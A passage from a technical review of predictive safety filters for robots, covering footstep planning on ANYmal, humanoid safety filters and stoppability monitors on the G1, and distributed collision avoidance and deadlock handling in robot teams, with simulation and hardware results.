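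Grandia and colleagues simulated five combinations on randomly displaced stones. "Landing only" means the planner constrains where the foot lands but not how it gets there.

| Planner | Fast controller | Steps taken | Missteps | Time outside the shrinking region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Barrier | 28 | 5 | 2.4 s |
| Barrier | No constraint | 140 | 6 | 2.3 s |
| Landing only | No constraint | 140 | 5 | 15.3 s |
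| Landing only | Barrier | 140 | 0 | 2.6 s |
| Barrier | Barrier | 140 | 0 | 0.4 s |

With the barrier only in the fast controller, the robot soon lost its balance, because the planner kept choosing unsafe footholds and the fast controller corrected them abruptly. With constraints only in the planner, the robot crossed but missed some stones by a few millimetres. On the real ANYmal, with its onboard computer, both barrier conditions held nearly all the time. The terrain map was prepared in advance, and the planner kept footholds at least 5 cm from the edges of the stones to allow for errors in the estimated position.

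This design avoids the discontinuity of contact by fixing in advance when each foot lands and on which stone. The equations are smooth between landings, so a gradient-based solver works. But the optimization can't switch to a different stone, whereas the sampling search for the Go2 can move a foot to another gap. The Go2 would probably benefit from a fast second layer, since most of its remaining contacts happened between footholds.

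### Humanoids with simple models and fast filters

The simplest way to avoid the terminal set is to choose a model in which the robot can stop instantly. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (Bena, Bahati and colleagues, 2025) represents the robot by its position on the floor and its heading, and treats its velocities as inputs. In this model, every position clear of fixed obstacles is safe because the robot can choose zero velocity. The parking filter by Jun and Joa could omit its terminal condition for nearly the same reason. The hard part is following the velocity commands closely enough, which is left to the learned walking controller.

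Bena and colleagues use a safety function $h$ that is zero at the obstacles and positive in free space. They compute it from an overhead camera image by solving Poisson's equation. The planner replans at 100 Hz and requires $h$ to keep at least a fixed fraction of its value from each step to the next. A real G1 carrying a long load turned sideways to fit through a narrow corridor, and both the G1 and a Go2 dodged a ball. They give no formal guarantee for changing surroundings, because the filter assumes that obstacles keep their current velocity.

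*SHIELD* (2025) also filters velocity commands on a real G1, using a barrier function, and *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) does so with a reachability method. Filtering velocity commands can't stop an arm from hitting a table. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, therefore apply barrier functions to the whole body, filtering both the motion a learned policy should copy and the joint commands it produces. In a simulated arm-crossing test, one policy collided with its own body in 37.6% of frames. Filtering its input reduced this to 8.5%, filtering its output to 0.35%, and filtering both to 0.02%. On a real G1 making a karate chop above a table, the output filter alone allowed small violations during fast movements, so Morton and colleagues recommend using both filters.

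These filters are fast. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports 2 kHz on a real humanoid with 33 joints. But they correct only the current instant. Morton and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to pass under a bar at head height. Bending forwards and bending backwards both satisfy the barrier condition at first, but bending backwards makes the robot unstable, so choosing correctly requires looking ahead.

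### Learning where a robot can still stop

Two groups have used simulation to learn something close to a terminal set. They fix one stopping controller and train a network to predict whether that controller will bring a G1 humanoid safely to a stand. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested their network on states recorded from a real G1 while it carried objects, but they simulated the stops. The network correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones, so it would often stop the robot unnecessarily.

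*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) trains two estimators and allows an upright stop only if both approve five readings in a row. Otherwise the robot goes limp in a controlled way. In simulation, this rule approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in a fall, compared with 114 when using a single pair of readings. The five-reading rule also rejected about 10% of the stops that would have succeeded. On a real G1, the stopping controller failed in 28 of 30 attempts during the motion that the estimator had rated most dangerous. Long and colleagues inferred these falls from the estimators' readings, so the falls are weaker evidence that the estimators are right.

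A predictive filter could use such a network as its terminal condition and accept a plan only if the robot can probably stop from the plan's last state. The network's errors would then carry over to the filter. When Sun and colleagues increased the floor's friction in simulation, the feet could no longer slip a little during hard braking, so the robot sometimes tipped over the edges of its feet. The share of unsafe states rose from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the network detected only 74.7% of them, down from 88.8%.

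## Robot teams: avoiding collisions with distributed filters

A safety filter for a single robot treats everything around it as an obstacle. In a team, some of those obstacles are robots with their own filters, and whether one robot's input is safe depends on what the others do at the same time. Suppose robots A and B face each other 1 m apart and must keep a distance of at least 0.3 m. If B stands still, A can safely move 0.7 m towards it, but if both robots do this, they collide. The minimum distance is a *coupled constraint*, a limit that involves the states of several robots.

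### One filter for the whole team

The most direct solution is a central filter that collects every robot's state and proposed input and solves one planning problem for the whole team. The usual feasibility proof still applies, because the team is one system whose state combines the states of all the robots. But the number of pairs that could collide rises from 6 with four robots to 28 with eight. Every command also depends on a radio link to the central computer, and if that computer fails, the whole team loses its filter.

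Rosetti, Pichierri and colleagues (2026), in *MROPE*, compared a central predictive filter with one filter per drone in simulations of drones following a moving target among obstacles. The filters ran at 7 Hz, which left 142 ms to compute each solution. With eight drones, the central filter took nearly 400 ms and the individual filters took less than 40 ms. The central filter met the deadline with four drones, but the team's average tracking error was about 50 cm, compared with about 10 cm for the individual filters. Rosetti and colleagues attribute part of this difference to chattering.

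Model predictive shielding, which simulates a fixed backup controller, also has a version for teams. *MAMPS* (2019) proves that this version keeps a team safe under any learned policy. According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), this kind of shielding needs to switch only some of the robots to the backup controller, but it doesn't scale because the shield is centralized.

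### Three ways to share the space

In the example, the robots have 0.7 m to share. The simplest rule splits it equally with a *separating plane* halfway between the robots, at right angles to the line that joins them. Each robot has to stay 0.15 m from the plane, so each may approach by at most 0.35 m. In general, if robots $i$ and $j$ are at $p_i$ and $p_j$ and must stay a distance $d$ apart, every planned position $p$ of robot $i$ has to satisfy

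$$
w^\top (p - m) \ge \frac{d}{2}, \qquad w = \frac{p_i-p_j}{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert}, \qquad m = \frac{p_i+p_j}{2} .
$$

The filters of Rosetti and colleagues use this condition. It is linear, and a robot needs only its neighbours' current positions to compute it.

The robots can also plan in turn, each treating the others' latest announced plans as moving obstacles and then announcing its own. *Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes planning against neighbours' latest plans as the basis of distributed MPC.

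The third option is for the robots to solve the joint problem by exchanging messages repeatedly, usually with ADMM, the operator-splitting method from the section on quadrotors. Each robot optimizes its own plan together with copies of its neighbours' plans. The robots then compare the copies with the originals, penalize the differences and solve again until they match. For a convex problem, this gives the same answer as a central filter, but it takes several rounds of messages per time step.

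Suppose A proposes to approach by 0.6 m and B by 0.3 m, and both can stop instantly. The joint solution in the table minimizes the sum of the squared changes.

| Method | A may approach by | B may approach by | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating plane | 0.35 m | 0.3 m | 0.063 m² |
| In turn, A first | 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.040 m² |
| In turn, B first | 0.4 m | 0.3 m | 0.040 m² |
| Joint solution | 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.020 m² |

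The plane leaves 5 cm unused because robot B doesn't need all of its half. If the robots plan one after another, they use all the space, but whichever robot plans first has an advantage.

### Keeping to the last announced plan

Recursive feasibility carries over to a team if every robot follows its last announced plan until it has a better one. If the announced plans are collision-free together and each ends with its robot at rest, then one time step later the remaining parts of the plans, each extended by one more step at rest, are still collision-free.

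Robot A now replans around the others' shifted plans. A solution exists because A's shifted plan is one. When B replans, its shifted plan is still valid because A has just planned around it. The same argument applies to the rest of the team.

The argument fails if A and B replan at the same time, since both may plan to use the same free space. It can also fail when the separating planes move with the robots. Suppose A starts at 0 m and plans to stop at 0.35 m, while B starts at 1 m and plans to stop at 0.7 m. One step later, A is at 0.25 m and B is at 0.7 m. The new plane is at 0.475 m, so A must stop by 0.325 m. If A is already braking as hard as it can, its filter has no solution, although the old plans would have kept the robots 0.35 m apart. Rosetti and colleagues make this less likely by softening the plane conditions from the second planned step onwards, but they leave a proof of recursive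 feasibility to future work.

In *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance*, Studt and Schildbach (2026) prove that robots can avoid collisions without exchanging messages. Each robot has a ball-shaped region around it that contains its entire backup plan, and the balls never overlap. At each step, a common rule either moves a ball to suit the robot's new state or leaves it in place. Every robot can work out the other robots' balls from those robots' observed states and previous balls. The proof requires exact models, exact measurements, synchronized clocks and robots that all follow the same rule. They tested the method only in simulation.

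A standstill works as a terminal set for most teams, provided the robots stop far enough apart. Aeroplanes need separate loops instead. At 20 m/s with a sideways acceleration of at most 5 m/s², a loop has a radius of at least 80 m, so the centres of two loops must be more than 160 m apart. For a platoon, a line of vehicles following each other closely, the terminal set can be driving at a common speed with fixed gaps.

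### Distributed certification of linear systems

Muntwiler, Wabersich and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, extended the 2018 certification scheme to networks of linear systems that influence each other physically, such as masses joined by springs. Subsystem $i$ follows

$$
x_i(k+1) = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i} A_{ij}\,x_j(k) + B_i\,u_i(k) + G_i\,w_i(k),
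$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains $i$ and its neighbours, and the disturbance $w_i$ is bounded. The limits may involve neighbours' states but must be linear. This suits a platoon, where each car stays behind the next. It doesn't directly suit robots that move freely on a floor, because A may pass B on the left or on the right but not along the average of the two paths.

As in the 2018 scheme, each plan has a tube around it. The tube's cross-section is one ellipsoid for the whole network, and each subsystem receives a share $\beta_i$ of it. The shares add up to at most 1. A larger share lets a subsystem's plan start further from the measured state, which makes it easier to match the proposed input. Neighbours can therefore trade shares at every time step. To ensure that the changes $\Delta\beta_j$ add up to zero without a central computer, each subsystem enforces

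$$
\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i,\; j\ne i} \frac{\Delta\beta_j}{n_j} = 0 ,
$$

where $n_j$ is the number of neighbours of $j$. Each $\Delta\beta_j$ appears in $n_j$ of these equations, so adding them all up gives the required total. The rule is stricter than necessary, and in a ring of five subsystems it allows no trading at all.

The terminal set has a similar structure. Each subsystem's plan must end in its own ellipsoid,

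$$
z_i^\top P_i\, z_i \le \alpha_i(k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i(k) \le \alpha ,
$$

whose size $\alpha_i$ changes over time. One ellipsoid may grow while others shrink, so a subsystem can move away from its target for a while if its neighbours need it to. Fixed ellipsoids would forbid this. The subsystems then minimize the total change to all the proposed inputs by exchanging messages with their neighbours. The feasibility proof shifts the whole network's plan by one step and sets all trades to zero.

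The numerical example was a chain of nine masses connected by springs and dampers. Each position had to stay within ±1 m, except that mass 2 could move only 0.1 m in one direction. The filter planned ahead 10 steps of 0.2 s each. The proposed controller braked mass 2 too slowly and would have let it pass its limit, so the filter braked it harder. Mass 8 needed no correction. The trading rule can't have helped mass 2, because in a chain of nine it leaves the shares of masses 2, 4, 6 and 8 unchanged.

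Over 20 simulations with different starting positions, a simple linear controller with the filter achieved a lower cost than a robust distributed MPC controller, with a median of 35% less solver time. The simulations ran on one laptop, so the times don't include communication.

### Recovery when a vehicle joins

A new team member can make the joint problem infeasible at once, for example when a car approaches the end of a platoon too fast. Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, therefore adapt the predictive control barrier function, which brings a single system back to its safe set, to teams. If every car's violation had to shrink at every step, recovery could be impossible. A car that is too close to the one ahead has to brake, which brings it closer to the car behind. Let $h_i$ measure the violation of car $i$, and let $\Delta h_i$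 be its required decrease. The terminal condition requires only that some input achieves

$$
h_i(k+1) - h_i(k) \le -\Delta h_i + b_i , \qquad \sum_i b_i \le 0 .
$$

One car's violation may therefore grow by up to $b_i - \Delta h_i$, as long as the total falls.

Before a vehicle joins or leaves, the team can solve the new problem once and check that the planned final states are close enough to the terminal set for recovery, and that no planned violation exceeds what each vehicle tolerates. If either check fails, the team rejects the request.

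In a simulation of 40 cars, two cars started in contact with the car ahead, and every controller commanded an acceleration of 10 m/s². The platoon still returned to within its limits. ADMM took an average of 15 rounds to solve the recovery problem. The estimated computing time hardly grew with the size of the platoon, but this estimate assumes that each car has its own processor and that messages arrive instantly.

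Ohnemus and colleagues also drove a platoon of real miniature cars, using a central solver. To test extreme cases, they switched off the joining checks and twice had a car join from behind at high speed. The cars temporarily broke their distance and speed limits, then recovered without colliding. The method treats the gap to the car ahead as part of each car's own state, which turns a coupled constraint into a local one. They leave other coupled constraints to future work.

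### Formation driving in Bonn

Dawood, Pan and colleagues at the University of Bonn trained a team of wheeled robots equipped with predictive filters to drive in formation, giving them a target only for the formation's centre (*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*, 2025). The lead author's thesis, *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, written under the surname Elnagdi (2026), describes a team of three robots that didn't communicate with each other. Each robot measured its distances to the other two and used a laser scanner to detect obstacles.

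Each robot's filter solves a nonlinear MPC problem that keeps the command close to the proposed one. It penalizes closeness to the two neighbours and the nearest obstacle with a term proportional to $e^{-2d}$, where $d$ is the distance. This penalty is about four times as large at 0.3 m as at 1 m. The problem has no terminal set and no minimum-distance constraint, so the evidence for safety is experimental.

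The average error in the distances between robots fell below 0.5 m within 1,000 training episodes with the filter, compared with about 4,000 without it. Counting episodes probably overstates the gain, because each episode ended at the first collision, so filtered episodes could last longer and supply more training data. In 1,000 simulated trials with obstacles, the trained team with the filter on reached its goal in 96.2% and never collided. When Elnagdi switched the filter off after training, the team reached its goal in 96% of trials but collided in 2.5%.

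Because each robot observes only two neighbours, the same policy also works in larger teams. Elnagdi tested each team size over 100 episodes without retraining. No robots collided, but larger teams ran out of time more often before reaching their goal.

| Number of robots | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached in time | 99% | 97% | 91% | 79% | 76% | 70% |

The policy also worked on three real Turtlebots without further training. In two runs from each of five starting arrangements, they reached their target without a collision. A team trained with another method and no filter collided in every arrangement. On an S-shaped path, the filtered team averaged 143 s and had no collisions, while the other team took 212 s and collided about seven times per run. Untrained policies also ran on the real robots with the filter active, but the full training was done in simulation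 because it would have taken about 100 hours on the robots.

A fixed penalty can make a filter too cautious in tight spaces. Elnagdi's later filter therefore adds a second learning agent, the supervisor, to adjust the penalty weights while the robot drives. The supervisor is penalized for collisions, for getting stuck and for departing from the proposed command when obstacles are far away, but it receives no information about the goal. In simulations with pillars and L-shaped walls, this filter had the best ratio of goals reached to collisions. A fixed, hand-tuned filter had no collisions but reached the fewest goals in the harder environments. The supervisor learns partly from collisions, so the filter is less safe during training. Elnagdi tested it only on single robots, so its effect on a team is unknown.

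### Lost messages, delay and robots that don't cooperate

A robot that misses a message can keep using the sender's old plan, but only if the sender also keeps to it. A sender should therefore adopt a new plan only after its neighbours have confirmed receiving it. If a confirmation gets lost, the neighbour that sent it has to avoid both the old and new plans until it hears more. With joint optimization, lost messages can leave the robots with plans that don't match, so they need the previous joint plan as a fallback. Muntwiler and colleagues note that the disturbance bound could also cover the error from an inexact joint solution.

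Robots need a wider safety margin when they receive each other's positions late. If robots broadcast their positions 10 times per second and each message takes 50 ms, the information can be 150 ms old. Two robots that approach each other at 2 m/s each may then be 0.6 m closer than they appear. In simulated flights with four drones, the controller in *RVC-NMPC* (2025) handled this delay and message rate, but the designer has to allow for both when choosing the collision radius.

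Other designs avoid exchanging plans. *Reference-Model-Guided Distributed MPC for UAV Swarm Formation Flying Under Switching Directed Graphs* (2026) predicts neighbours' motion from their current relative states with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements. This saves bandwidth, but nothing requires a neighbour to follow its predicted path.

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves that drones don't collide even if others vanish without warning or new ones join. Drones that sense each other stay on their own sides of a boundary, and those out of sensing range are too far apart to collide within one time step. New drones must appear at a safe distance. The proof is simple partly because a drone in this model can always stay where it is, whereas a real drone needs room to brake.

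All these rules assume that the other robots follow them. If some may not, a filter can plan for the worst input that each of the others could apply, as *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) proposes. In the example with 0.7 m to share, if B can move 0.5 m in one step, A may approach by at most 0.2 m. If B can move 0.8 m, A has to retreat by at least 0.1 m. When one robot finds an input that is safe against these worst inputs, the whole team is safe for that step. But such an input may not exist, even where a central filter would have a solution.

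### Deadlock

Robots can also get stuck without colliding. If two robots drive straight at each other and each has its goal behind the other, they stop 0.3 m apart. Each controller keeps commanding forward motion, and the closest input to that command that the separating plane allows is to stand still. Elnagdi attributes the growing number of timeouts in larger teams to robots blocking each other, because each filter treats its neighbours as stationary and does not plan for them to move out of the way.

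A small random push starts the robots moving again, but *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) points out that the filter that caused the deadlock may cause it again. The paper's algorithm declares a deadlock when the commands are almost zero but the robots are still far from their goals. It then switches to a separate controller that resolves the deadlock before the robots resume their task. The algorithm is guaranteed to work for teams of two and three robots.

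Symmetry causes many deadlocks, so another remedy is to treat the robots differently from one another. In *Distributed Motion Coordination Using Convex Feasible Set Based Model Predictive Control* (2021), two vehicles side by side at the same speed both need to move into the lane between them, and they block each other. Giving one a higher target speed lets them merge one behind the other. Unlike priority rules, this adds no constraints to the optimization. *Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning with Feasibility Guarantee and Deadlock Resolution* (2022) combines a scheme for resolving deadlocks with separating planes and a feasibility proof for robots among dense obstacles. For the Bonn robots, Elnagdi proposes forecasting several possible paths for each neighbour, so that a filter can plan for a neighbour to move aside.
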